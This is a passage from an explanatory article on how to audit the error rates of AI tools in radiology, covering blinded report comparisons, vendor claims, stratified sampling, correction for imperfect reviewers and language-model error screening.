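The 55 misses are not equally serious, and an error count that treats them alike doesn't measure how serious each one was. Goldberg-Stein told Medical News Today that small aneurysms may still matter, because the risk depends on shape and location as well as size (O'Sullivan). But nobody yet knows whether finding more of them improves patients' health, and some patients may get only years of follow-up scans and worry.

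Hiding the output also puts patients at risk. In a shadow-mode test, software can mark a dangerous aneurysm while the signed report describes the arteries as normal. Experts should therefore review such disagreements quickly, and the hospital should correct the report whenever they confirm a miss.

### When radiologists can see the output

Northwell has also reviewed disagreements between radiologists and the AI when the radiologists could see its results. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes the network's process for Aidoc's lung-clot software. Between September 2021 and February 2023, radiologists read 32,501 scans and disagreed with the AI on 708. Experts sided with the radiologist in 545 of these cases (77 percent) and with the AI in 163, and the hospital corrected reports where necessary.

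In the rebuilt table for the aneurysm study, the radiologist was right in only 76 of 142 disagreements, or 54 percent. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but showing radiologists the AI's output would raise the share of disagreements in which they are right. A radiologist who sees a correct mark will often accept it, so no disagreement is recorded. The disagreements that remain are mostly cases in which the radiologist considered the AI's answer and rejected it.

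A scan also never reaches the experts if a radiologist defers to a false AI result, because the report and the AI then agree. Reviewing disagreements works well in shadow mode but misses most AI-induced errors once radiologists can see the output. The 98 percent agreement in the lung-clot study can't show how many radiologists reached the AI's conclusion independently. According to Carey, Goldberg-Stein acknowledged that the results couldn't fully measure the AI's influence on the radiologists.

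A good result in shadow mode also doesn't guarantee that radiologists will benefit. Ridley's *Deep learning helps detect intracranial aneurysms* reports that eight clinicians raised their sensitivity from 83.1 to 89 percent when they could see the output of HeadXNet, a Stanford algorithm. But *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found that readers of MRI scans who used a different algorithm took longer and showed no significant improvement.

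A trial can measure how radiologists behave when they see an AI's output while keeping a current baseline for reading without its help. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* is the protocol for IDEAL, a trial that randomly assigns each patient's scan to a real AI or a sham one. The sham mimics the real system but gives no help in finding aneurysms, so radiologists shouldn't be able to tell which one they have. If the output were simply withheld, they would notice and might read more carefully.

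But the sham could itself cause misses, because a radiologist who believes the software is real may feel reassured and stop searching when it doesn't mark an aneurysm. The real AI would then look better than it would against an unaided radiologist. A third group without any AI would show whether this happened.

A baseline from shadow mode also goes out of date. Suppose radiologists working alone make errors on 3 percent of inpatient scans and 1 percent of outpatient scans (all figures are invented). If the hospital scans equal numbers of each, its baseline is 2 percent. A year later, three-quarters of the scans are of outpatients, and the baseline has fallen to 1.5 percent although the radiologists are no more accurate on either group. If the error rate with the AI visible is then 2 percent, an auditor using the old baseline would conclude that the AI had made no difference, when it was adding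 a net 50 errors per 10,000 scans. Separate baselines for each setting would correct for this change, but not for new staff, heavier workloads or skills that radiologists lose through relying on the AI.

The AI's own errors also change with imaging settings and software updates. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* tested Aidoc's aneurysm algorithm with different radiation doses and image reconstruction methods, both of which a hospital may change when it replaces a scanner. *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* found that an update to one aneurysm detector for MRI scans cut false alarms from 1.16 to 0.88 per scan, with almost the same sensitivity.

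A hospital can update its count of the AI's omissions and false alarms by running a new version in shadow mode before releasing it. But if radiologists can still see the old version's output, their readings are no longer unaided. To renew its baseline for human error, the hospital would have to hide both versions' output on a random share of scans.

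## Scoring AI and human reports without knowing which is which

Northwell's comparison covered a single condition, but a chest X-ray report usually describes the lungs, heart, bones and any tubes in the patient. To compare whole reports, researchers take X-rays that radiologists have already reported without an AI draft and have an AI system report on each. Other radiologists then mark the errors in both reports without knowing which one the AI wrote. Errors in the human reports are baseline errors, and errors in the AI reports are the ones radiologists would have to catch if they used those reports as drafts. The method can't count AI-induced errors, because no radiologist signs a report after reading the AI's version.

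### The human report as answer key

Many evaluations never check the human report for errors. Developers usually rely on software that scores an AI report by its similarity to the radiologist's, as Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) explain in *ReXamine-Global*. If the radiologist made a mistake, an AI that repeats it scores higher than one that gets the finding right.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each report the same 100 X-rays and each get 10 wrong (all figures invented). On three of the X-rays, they make the same error. With the radiologist's reports as the answer key, the AI appears to have made 14 errors: seven of its own, plus seven where it was right and the radiologist was wrong. The three shared errors are not counted. The AI's apparent error rate is 14 percent and the radiologist's is zero, although the true rate for both is 10 percent.

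Similarity scores also depend on style. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 240 reports from six countries in a standard style without changing their content. Six of the seven automatic measures they tested gave imitation AI reports higher scores when the answer key was in the same style.

Expert reviewers who see the original report as a reference can repeat its mistakes. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) criticize an earlier study for this risk. Their own raters marked errors in both the AI and human reports under the same rules.

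### Flamingo-CXR on Indian and American X-rays

Tanno and colleagues tested Flamingo-CXR, a Google system that writes a report from one frontal chest X-ray. The system is now old, but the study was an early attempt at a fair comparison. The researchers recruited 16 certified radiologists in India and gave each report to two of them. The radiologists did not know whether a person or the AI had written the report. They marked any passage they disagreed with, gave a reason, wrote a replacement and judged whether the error was clinically significant, meaning it could harm the patient or affect treatment.

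The 554 cases came from five centres of an Indian hospital group and from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a hospital in Boston.

| Cases | Errors per AI report (significant) | Errors per human report (significant) |
|---|---|---|
| India, 50 normal | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.08) |
| India, 200 abnormal | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.11) |
| US, 272 abnormal | 0.41 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.10) |

The AI's best result, on the 50 normal Indian cases, is also the least certain because it rests on so few errors. Two raters assessed each case, so 0.04 and 0.09 amount to about four and nine marked errors in 100 assessments. On abnormal American X-rays, AI reports had about three times as many errors as human ones, and the AI also did worse on the 32 normal American cases. An average over all 554 cases would mostly reflect how many came from each country.

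The comparison was blinded but still uneven. Raters saw only the frontal image, while the original radiologists often had earlier scans and the patient's history. If a report referred to an earlier scan that the rater couldn't see, the reference counted as an error. Tanno and colleagues had removed American reports with such references from the AI's training data, so the rule probably penalised the human reports more.

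The marking form also had no category for omitted findings. Raters could correct a false "no pleural effusion" or add a missing finding to a replacement sentence, but the study probably undercounted omissions in both kinds of report.

Among cases where at least one report contained a significant error, only one of the two did in 73 percent of American cases and 79 percent of Indian ones. When the error was only in the AI's report, a radiologist who would have been right alone could adopt it from an AI draft. When both reports contained an error, they may have shared it or been wrong about different things.

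The raters also compared the two reports side by side. In more than 60 percent of cases in each country, at least one of the two raters considered the AI's report as good as the original or better, but individual raters took this view in only 43 percent of the American assessments. If two raters each accept the AI's report 43 percent of the time, and decide independently, at least one of them will accept it in 1 − 0.57² = 68 percent of cases. *ChestX-Transcribe* quotes the later journal version's figures, which are 56.1 percent for intensive-care X-rays and 77.7 percent for the other patients.

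Finally, the researchers inserted the raters' corrections into the AI reports and had different radiologists compare the results with the original human reports. At least one rater found the corrected report as good or better in 66 percent of the American cases, up from 54 percent before correction. A corrected report resembles an AI draft that a radiologist has reviewed and signed, but the raters who made the corrections had been told to look for errors, and nobody counted the errors that remained.

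### MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic

*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger comparison. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed the system, MAIRA-X, which also uses earlier images and reports. The researchers selected 600 X-ray examinations from 2023, each of a different patient. Half matched the mix of patients expected in actual use, and the other half all showed tubes or catheters, including rare and misplaced ones.

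Six senior radiologists and three residents reviewed the reports, with two seniors and one resident assigned to each. They did not know whether AI or a person had written a report, and they saw any earlier X-rays as well as the current ones. They could correct a sentence or add a missing one, but were instructed not to change the style. An error counted as critical if it could compromise safety or lead to mistakes in the patient's care.

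| Share with at least one | Original reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Error of any kind | 15.4% | 20.6% |
| Omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |

The rate of critical errors was about 50% higher in the AI reports than in the human reports, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0057), though the abstract calls the rates "comparable". Most of the AI's excess errors were omissions, which Flamingo-CXR's raters had no proper way to record.

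Sharma and colleagues also list a critical error rate of 18 percent for Flamingo-CXR reports. The difference between 18 and 4.6 percent is not reliable evidence of a fourfold improvement, because the 18 percent comes from different patients and different reviewers, who had fewer images to check against. Only the original Mayo reports allow a direct comparison.

The percentages also seem to be shares of reviews rather than of reports. Sharma and colleagues give the AI's critical-error rate as 4.6 percent, plus or minus 1.0. That margin fits a sample of 1,800 reviews (three for each of the 600 AI reports), whereas a sample of 600 reports would give a margin of about 1.7. If so, reviewers recorded a critical error in about 83 of 1,800 reviews. As many as 83 of the 600 AI reports, or 14 percent, could then have a critical error recorded by at least one reviewer, if no two reviewers recorded one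 in the same report.

The AI and original reports again had similar totals but different types of error. In the half of the sample with more tubes, the original reports scored 0.75 out of 1 for misplaced tubes on an automated measure, and the AI reports scored 0.40. The AI's training data included few misplaced tubes. Reviewers' scores also differed between male and female patients for the AI reports but not for the originals. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this was because the harder half had a higher share of men, but that should have affected the original reports too.

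### Whether the blinding worked

Both studies hid the source of each report, but reviewers can still guess it. In *The detectability paradox* (2026), medical experts correctly told human from machine-written medical documents about 60 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. A text classifier was right 98 percent of the time, so the documents differed in style in ways that reviewers could learn to recognize.

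A reviewer who recognises an AI report and distrusts AI may look harder for errors in it. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* (2026), a blinded study of spine MRI reports, a board-certified radiologist gave the findings in AI reports a median score of 2 and those in radiologists' reports a 3. The AI reports may have been worse, but if the radiologist recognised them by their style, prejudice could account for part of the gap.

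Researchers could ask reviewers to guess the source of each report, although a reviewer may guess "AI" because the report contains an error. They could also rewrite both reports in one style, as Banerjee and colleagues did for a different purpose. The Mayo researchers did something similar when they used GPT-4o to clean up the original reports before training the AI on them and replaced very short normal reports with a standard text stating that the lungs were clear and the heart outline normal. This probably made the two sources harder to tell apart. But if the reviewers' copies were edited the same way, some errors counted as human may have come from GPT-4o or the standard text rather than the radiologist.

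### How far reviewers agreed

Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*. Each reviewer's scores put the reports in order, from those with critical errors to those acceptable as written. If *m* reviewers each rank *n* reports, then

*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

*S* is the sum of the squared differences between each report's rank total and the average rank total. *W* is 1 if all reviewers rank the reports identically and 0 if every report has the same rank total. These reviewers gave many reports the same score, so calculating *W* requires a version of the formula that corrects for ties.

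Suppose three reviewers rank four reports 1-2-3-4, 1-3-2-4 and 2-1-4-3. The reports' rank totals are 4, 6, 9 and 11, with an average of 7.5. *S* is therefore 29 and *W* is 12 × 29 / (9 × 60), or 0.64.

At Mayo, *W* was 0.44, which Sharma and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. That is generous for only three reviewers, because three people scoring at random would produce a *W* of about 0.33 on average, since three rankings can't all be opposites of each other. The average rank correlation between two reviewers is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), which is only 0.16 for *m* = 3 reviewers.

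Agreement on individual corrections was also low. Reviewers marked 302 wrong sentences or omissions in the original reports, but only 44 of them (14.57 percent) were marked by more than one reviewer. For AI reports, the figure was 74 of 369 (20.05 percent). These percentages overstate agreement, because two reviewers counted as agreeing even if they changed the same sentence in different ways or added different sentences to the same report. In one case, two reviewers counted as agreeing that a report had an omission, although one added a healed arm fracture and the other added that there was no free air under the diaphragm.

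If every mark had identified a real error, and all errors were equally easy to find, an overlap of 14.57 percent would mean that each reviewer found only about 14 percent of the errors in the original reports. Together they would have missed nearly two-thirds of the errors. Experienced radiologists are unlikely to miss so much, so many of the marks were probably false alarms or matters of judgement.

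Residents called errors critical more often than senior radiologists did, so a panel with more residents would have found a higher rate of critical errors in the same reports.

### Settling disagreements

A majority vote removes most false alarms, but it also discards any real error that only one reviewer notices. One original report at Mayo described a collapsed lung. One of the three reviewers added that the changed outline of the heart raised the possibility of tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the heart and can kill within minutes. The other two accepted the report unchanged, so a majority vote would have recorded no error.

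Discussion suits such cases better, because the reviewer who noticed the sign can point to it and the others can look again. But a senior or confident reviewer may dominate, and the first opinion offered may anchor the rest, so reviewers should record their scores independently before they talk. Discussion also takes longer than a vote, and another group might reach a different conclusion.

Adding a third reviewer only when two disagree takes fewer reviews than having three people review every report. If the third reviewer works independently and is as accurate as the others, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. The table shows how the counting rule changes the result if 4 percent of reports contain an error and each reviewer flags 80 percent of those reports and passes 95 percent of the rest (all figures are invented).

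| Rule | Erroneous reports flagged | Correct reports flagged | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 5% | 8.0% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| Majority of three, or two plus a third for disputes | 89.6% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

Two reviewers would disagree on about 10 percent of reports, so calling in a third only when they disagree takes about 2.1 reviews per report instead of three. The table assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. In practice they tend to overlook the same subtle findings, so extra reviewers help less than the table suggests. A third reviewer who knows the first two opinions isn't independent either.

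At Mayo, the three most senior radiologists reconsidered every report that at least one reviewer had marked as critical, and decided by majority. The rate of critical errors fell from 4.7 to 3.1 percent for AI reports and from 3.0 to 1.2 percent for the radiologists' original reports. The gap in percentage points hardly changed, but the ratio of the AI's rate to the radiologists' rose from about 1.6 to about 2.6. With so few confirmed errors, neither ratio is precise. Because the panel saw only reports already marked as critical, it could remove false alarms but couldn't find errors that all three initial reviewers had missed. Reviewing only discordant cases has the same weakness.

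### Correcting for imperfect review

In the table, a single reviewer reports twice the true error rate. Out of 10,000 reports, 400 contain an error, and the reviewer flags 320 of them. The reviewer also flags 480 of the 9,600 correct reports, or 5 percent. The reviewer therefore flags 800 reports, most of them correct, and reports an error rate of 8 percent instead of 4 percent.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978, reverses this calculation. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. If *p* is the true error rate, *Se* the reviewer's sensitivity (the share of erroneous reports flagged) and *Sp* the specificity (the share of correct reports passed), the apparent rate is

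apparent rate = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (apparent rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With the figures above, *p* = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 0.04, the true rate of 4 percent.

When errors are rare, the estimated true error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's specificity. If specificity were 97 percent, the same apparent rate of 8 percent would imply a true rate of 6.5 percent. If it were 92 percent, the true rate would be zero, because every flag would be a false alarm.

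The formula can produce a negative error rate, which means the assumed sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with the data. For example, the specificity for critical errors at Mayo can't be 95 percent, because false alarms alone would then have produced an apparent rate of 5 percent, more than reviewers recorded for either kind of report.

A department therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on reports whose status is known, and that measurement adds uncertainty. In an example by Edwards and colleagues, 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the test's specificity had been estimated from only 32 people without the virus.

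An audit faces the same problem. Suppose reviewers flag 8 percent of a representative sample of 1,000 reports, and the auditors estimate the reviewers' sensitivity from 100 reports with known errors and their specificity from 400 reports known to be correct. The corrected error rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 7.6 percent. More than half the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so adding reports known to be correct would narrow the interval more than adding reports with known errors.

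Imperfect review can also obscure the difference between AI and human error rates. If the true rates are 6 percent for AI and 4 percent for humans, a reviewer with the accuracy above would report 9.5 and 8 percent. The AI's error rate is 50 percent higher but would appear only 19 percent higher. If reviewers catch only 60 percent of AI errors because the reports are fluent, the AI's apparent rate drops to 8.3 percent, close to the apparent human rate of 8 percent.

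Edwards and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group unless there is good reason to think the groups have the same values. A blinded audit would therefore test reviewers on known AI reports and known human reports. Some of the incorrect reports can be created by planting errors, although errors that are easy to spot will make reviewers look too sensitive. For many of the remaining reports, a CT scan taken soon after the X-ray can show whether the report was right, because it shows findings that the X-ray leaves in doubt. But doctors order CT mostly for sicker patients, so a test set built this way would contain few of the ordinary normal X-rays on which specificity matters most.

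## AI drafting across a national radiology practice

The blinded comparisons each covered a few hundred reports. Radiology Partners, an American company with more than 4,000 radiologists in its network, now uses AI to draft more than 37,000 reports a day, about three times the number of AI-drafted reports in the whole Northwestern study. No expert panel could check them all, so any error rate has to come from a sample. How auditors draw that sample and combine the results can change the estimated rate by a factor of two or more.

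### What Mosaic announced

The drafts come from vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text. They are built by Cognita Imaging, the AI laboratory of Radiology Partners' subsidiary Mosaic Clinical Technologies. According to Mosaic, the models draft findings from the current examination, the previous one and the patient's clinical context, and the radiologist confirms, edits or rejects them. By 22 October 2026, the models had drafted findings for nearly 8 million examinations, including about 6.3 million X-rays and 1.7 million CT scans.

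The models are still investigational, and radiologists use them under a research protocol meant to support FDA authorization. In March 2026, the agency gave the chest X-ray model a Breakthrough Device designation, which is intended to speed up review but is not an approval.

Mosaic announced its results in November 2026 and posted two papers on its web page for the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI in Radiology* (2026) covers the findings through an interview with Nina Kottler, Mosaic's chief medical AI officer. The figures below are therefore the company's claims about its own product.

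Mosaic's researchers ran the models on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already read without AI, and compared the AI drafts with the original reports for 50 conditions. Panels of board-certified radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases in which a finding appeared in the draft, the original report or both, without knowing which source it came from. Mosaic uses the term "enhanced detection rate" for the additional findings that the panels confirmed.

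| Examinations | Number | Conditions | Average gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 71,707 | 35 | 40.9% | 5.2–109.6% |
| Chest X-ray | 100,000 | 10 | 43.4% | 12.7–57.5% |
| Bone, joint and abdominal X-ray | 66,198 | 5 | 23.9% | 6.8–45.8% |

Mosaic's headline gain of about 40 percent matches the average over the 50 conditions (39.7 percent), which weights rare and common conditions equally. Mosaic doesn't state the denominator in the release, but a gain of 109.6 percent is possible only if it divides the additional findings by those the radiologists had reported. The models would then have added about 40 findings for every 100 in the original reports, so the radiologists had found at most 100 of 140, or 71 percent. Both figures are almost the same as Northwell's for brain aneurysms.

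Some of the gains are surprisingly large. A gain of 73.4 percent for fractures on head CT implies that radiologists reported at most 58 percent of them, and the 40.6 percent gain for free air in the abdomen, often a sign of a perforated bowel, implies at most 71 percent. Mosaic describes its CT conditions as "broadly-defined", which may explain part of this. The additional findings could include healed fractures that the radiologist didn't think worth mentioning and air that normally remains in the abdomen after an operation.

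Mosaic also doesn't say in the announcement how many of the radiologists' correct findings the models missed for any of its 50 conditions. In those cases, a draft could lead a radiologist to omit a finding. Like the experts at Northwell, the panels didn't review cases that neither the radiologists nor the models had flagged, so they didn't count findings that both had missed.

In a separate rating of errors, reviewers found no error in 91.2 percent of the chest X-ray drafts and 83.0 percent of the original reports. For the other X-rays, 3.7 percent of drafts and 6.5 percent of original reports contained a clinically significant error. Mosaic says the rate of significant errors in drafts was comparable to or lower than that in original reports for every model, but it doesn't give those rates for CT or chest X-rays.

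At Mosaic, reviewers found some error in 17.0 percent of original chest X-ray reports and 8.8 percent of AI reports. At Mayo, the figures were 15.4 and 20.6 percent. The error rates for original reports are close, so Cognita's models may be better than Mayo's. But Mosaic doesn't state which examinations the reviewers rated for errors. If those examinations came from the subset with flagged findings, the patients were sicker than the practice's usual patients.

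### Why these rates don't give the error rate of signed reports

The 3.7 percent describes drafts that no radiologist had edited, and the 6.5 percent describes radiologists who had no draft. Patients now receive reports that radiologists have edited from drafts, and these could be better or worse than either. If *D* is the share of drafts with an error, *r* the retained-error rate and *e* the share of reports that end up wrong although the draft was right, then, with at most one error per report,

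error rate of signed reports = *D* × *r* + (1 − *D*) × *e*

Mosaic's figures give only *D*, which is 3.7 percent for bone, joint and abdominal X-rays. Suppose radiologists retain half of the draft errors and introduce significant errors into 0.5 percent of the reports with a correct draft (both figures are invented). Then 2.3 percent of the reports they sign would contain a significant error. If they instead retained 90 percent of the draft errors and introduced errors into 4 percent of the other reports, for instance by deleting correct findings they didn't believe, the rate would be 7.2 percent. This is higher than the 6.5 percent without AI, even though the drafts are as good as in the first scenario.

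Mosaic's efficiency figures don't measure diagnostic errors. Radiologists who had read at least 50 drafted examinations were 27 percent more efficient on CT and 31 percent more efficient on X-rays than they had been before using the drafts. These averages exclude radiologists who gave up on the drafts early, and they have the same weaknesses as the before-and-after comparison in the Northwestern study. In March, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reported a preliminary gain of 18 percent for chest X-rays. If efficiency on the same examinations has risen since then, the cause could be better models, more practice or less checking.

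EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a prospective study of four commercial AI systems. The systems saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

Mosaic says it checks for over-reliance on the AI by continuously monitoring how often radiologists keep or change drafted findings and how long they take to sign. Jason Poff, its director of clinical AI, calls the early quality results "encouraging". These measures can help an auditor decide where to look, but they can't show whether a report is right.

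*Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* reports a smaller study that made the comparison missing from the announcement. Five radiologists read chest X-rays in one session without AI and in another with AI-generated preliminary reports. Two experienced chest radiologists then assessed the reports from both sessions, and the researchers checked factual correctness on a subset of 258 X-rays. A practice could make the same comparison on a sample of its own cases, although radiologists who know they are in a study may check drafts more carefully than usual.

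### Aidoc's First Read

Aidoc, which makes the aneurysm software used at Northwell, has a competing product called First Read. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes how Aidoc also evaluated reports that clinicians wrote with the help of AI drafts. Across more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45 percent for CT and 31 percent for chest X-rays.

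If the figures hold up, they are more relevant to patients than Mosaic's, because they concern finished reports. But Yesil's short blog post doesn't describe the study's design. It gives no starting rate, so a 45 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 to 5.5 percent or from 2 to 1.1 percent. It also doesn't define a discrepancy. If the reference reading came from a second radiologist who had seen the same draft, anchoring could make the two agree more often without making either more accurate.

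Even if total errors really fell, the number of AI-induced errors would remain unknown. Aidoc (2026) itself lists automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting. First Read was still investigational in summer 2026, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting*.

### Choosing which reports to review

To measure the error rate of signed reports, experts have to check a sample of them against the images. The simplest method is simple random sampling, which gives every report the same chance of selection.

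The precision of a random sample depends on how many reports the experts review and hardly at all on how many the practice signs. If 2 percent of 1,000 sampled reports are wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 percent, whether the sample represents one day's 37,000 reports or all 8 million. A national practice can therefore estimate its overall error rate with no more reviews than a single large hospital would need.

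But a simple random sample contains few reports from small groups. About 79 percent of Mosaic's drafts are for X-rays, so 1,000 random reports would include only about 210 CT scans. Mosaic Clinical Technologies says more than 2,200 radiologists in 74 affiliated practices use its reporting software. If the drafts were spread evenly across those practices, each would contribute 13 or 14 reports to the sample, far too few to identify a practice with a serious problem.

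Stratified sampling avoids this. The auditors divide the reports into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. The error rate for the whole practice is then a weighted average in which each stratum counts according to its share of all reports:

overall rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

*W* is a stratum's share of all reports and *p* is the error rate that reviewers found in it. With *n* reports reviewed per stratum, the standard error is

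√[*W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ + …]

Suppose that radiologists sign 90 percent of drafts unchanged and edit the other 10 percent, and that experts review 500 reports from each group (all figures invented):

| Drafts | Share of all reports | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed unchanged | 90% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.9 points |
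| Edited | 10% | 500 | 40 | 8% | 0.8 points |

The overall error rate is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 2.5 percent. An auditor who pooled the two samples would find 45 errors in 1,000 reports, or 4.5 percent, which is too high because edited reports make up half the sample but only a tenth of the practice's work. At 37,000 reports a day, the auditor would estimate about 1,670 wrong reports a day instead of about 630.

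More than half of the wrong reports were signed unchanged, even though the error rate for unchanged reports is only an eighth of the rate for edited ones. A manager who saw the two rates might review only edited reports and miss most of the errors. The missed errors would also be the ones of most interest, because an error in an unchanged draft came from the AI, although the radiologist might have made it anyway.

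Reviewing equal numbers of unchanged and edited reports gives a usable rate for edited reports, with a margin of about 2.4 points instead of the 5.3 from a simple random sample of 1,000. The equal split is very slightly less precise for the overall rate, with a margin of 0.82 points instead of 0.80. An auditor who cared only about the overall rate would review roughly 770 unchanged and 230 edited reports, which would cut the margin to about 0.7 points.

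A draft should count as edited only if the radiologist changes its findings. If changes to wording also counted, every report from a radiologist who habitually changes commas would count as edited.

Auditors can also define strata by examination type, site and AI version. SimonMed (2026), an outpatient imaging company, reports that further training on more than 150,000 of its own examinations raised a drafting model's sensitivity for lung nodules from 62.6 to 80.8 percent, with a modest loss of specificity. Two sites that run differently trained versions of one model could therefore have quite different errors. If a new version is introduced mid-month, the auditors should split the month at that date.

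The number of strata grows quickly, though. Two types of examination, 74 practices and two kinds of draft make 296 strata, and even ten reports from each would take nearly 3,000 reviews without giving a reliable rate for any of them. A more practical design uses a few large strata and spreads each sample across the sites in proportion to their volume. Auditors can then compare sites over a year instead of a month.

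### Adding suspicious reports

Auditors may also want to review reports that are likely to contain errors, such as those that a radiologist signed within seconds or that a later scan contradicted. With an enriched sample like this, auditors find more errors per hour of review, and the practice can correct them. To calculate an error rate from the sample, auditors need to know each report's chance of selection. If they select one report in 20 from a group, each error they find in that group counts as 20 in the estimate.

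Suppose a practice signs 10,000 reports, 200 of them suspiciously fast (these figures are again invented). Experts review all 200 and find 12 wrong. They also review a random 490 of the other 9,800, or one in 20, and find seven wrong. The estimated total is 12 + 7 × 20 = 152 wrong reports, or 1.5 percent, whereas pooling the samples would give 19 out of 690, or 2.8 percent. If a manager had picked the 50 worst-looking of the 200 fast reports, those 50 could not be used to estimate errors in the other 150.

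None of these designs shows which errors the AI caused. To find out, the practice still needs to withhold the draft at random in some cases and compare the overall weighted rates with and without visible drafts. Comparing edited reports with cases where the draft was withheld would be misleading, because radiologists probably edit more when a case is difficult or a draft is poor.

Mosaic's radiologists sign more than 100,000 reports a day with its reporting software, and the image models draft only about 37,000 examinations. The other reports can't serve as an AI-free control group, because the software also drafts the impression from the findings the radiologist dictates. When a radiologist describes a finding such as a lung nodule, the software adds the practice's recommendation for follow-up. If it does the same for drafted findings, a false nodule in the image model's draft could also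 lead to a recommendation for an unnecessary scan, and a reviewer should trace both the finding and the recommendation to the same error.

### When reviewers find no errors

A clean sample doesn't mean that there are no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random reports is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one for which this chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

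*p* = 3/*n*

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 reports without an error, the limit is 1 percent, because a practice with that error rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of a clean sample. At 37,000 drafted reports a day, 1 percent is 370 wrong reports every day.

To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, or 37 reports a day, experts would have to review 3,000 reports without finding an error. If each review took five minutes, this would take 250 hours. The rule applies separately to every group the practice wants to make a claim about, so finding no errors in 300 X-ray reports doesn't establish a limit for CT reports. A limit of 1 percent for each of 74 practices would require 22,200 reviews, or 1,850 hours.

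The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80 percent, the limit after 300 clean reviews rises from 1 to 1.25 percent, or about 460 reports a day. Since reviewers at Mayo often disagreed about what was wrong with a report, a single reviewer's clean sample deserves some scepticism.

### Language models as a first screen

Software could reduce this work by reading every report and passing only the doubtful ones to experts. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) tested such a screen on 1,000 reports from a public American database, with 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. The researchers compared a single prompt, which did everything at once, with two longer procedures. The longest had three passes:

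1. A small, cheap model removed headers and technical notes and kept the findings and impression.
2. A more capable model listed possible errors in the remaining text.
3. The same capable model checked each possible error again in the context of the full report and dropped those it judged to be false alarms.

Two physicians then examined every report that the software had flagged, and two radiologists made the final decision.

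| Procedure | Reports flagged per 1,000 | Confirmed errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 192 | 12 | 6.3% |
| Two passes | 164 | 13 | 7.9% |
| Three passes | 88 | 14 | 15.9% |

Compared with the single prompt, the three-pass procedure more than halved the number of reports to review without losing any confirmed errors, but five of every six flags were still false alarms. In a sample of false alarms from the three-pass version, about half came from clinically equivalent wording, and most of the rest came from contradictions that did not exist. Precision, the share of flagged reports that contained an error, fell to 8.1 percent when the researchers replaced the capable model with a smaller one.

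The researchers deliberately chose reports that no physician had marked as erroneous in the database, and still confirmed 14 errors that a practice relying on clinicians' complaints would have missed.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher precision, 56.5 percent, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. They ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 emergency reports and confirmed 117 errors. But they counted spelling mistakes, wrong dates and punctuation as errors, whereas the three-pass study treated typographical errors as false alarms. Precision also rises when errors are more common, even if the software is no better at detecting them. A practice choosing between two screening tools would have to test both on its own reports, using the same definition of error.

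At the price the researchers paid, using the three-pass procedure at Mosaic's volume would cost about $206 a day in model fees. If it flagged reports at the same rate as in the study, it would send experts about 3,300 a day. Reviewing those at one minute each would take 54 hours every day, so even a much improved screen would probably have to send experts only a sample of the reports it flagged.

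Experts in the three-pass study reviewed only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors the software missed. An auditor who used those reports alone would assume it missed none. To estimate the number of missed errors, experts also have to review a random sample of the reports the software did not flag.

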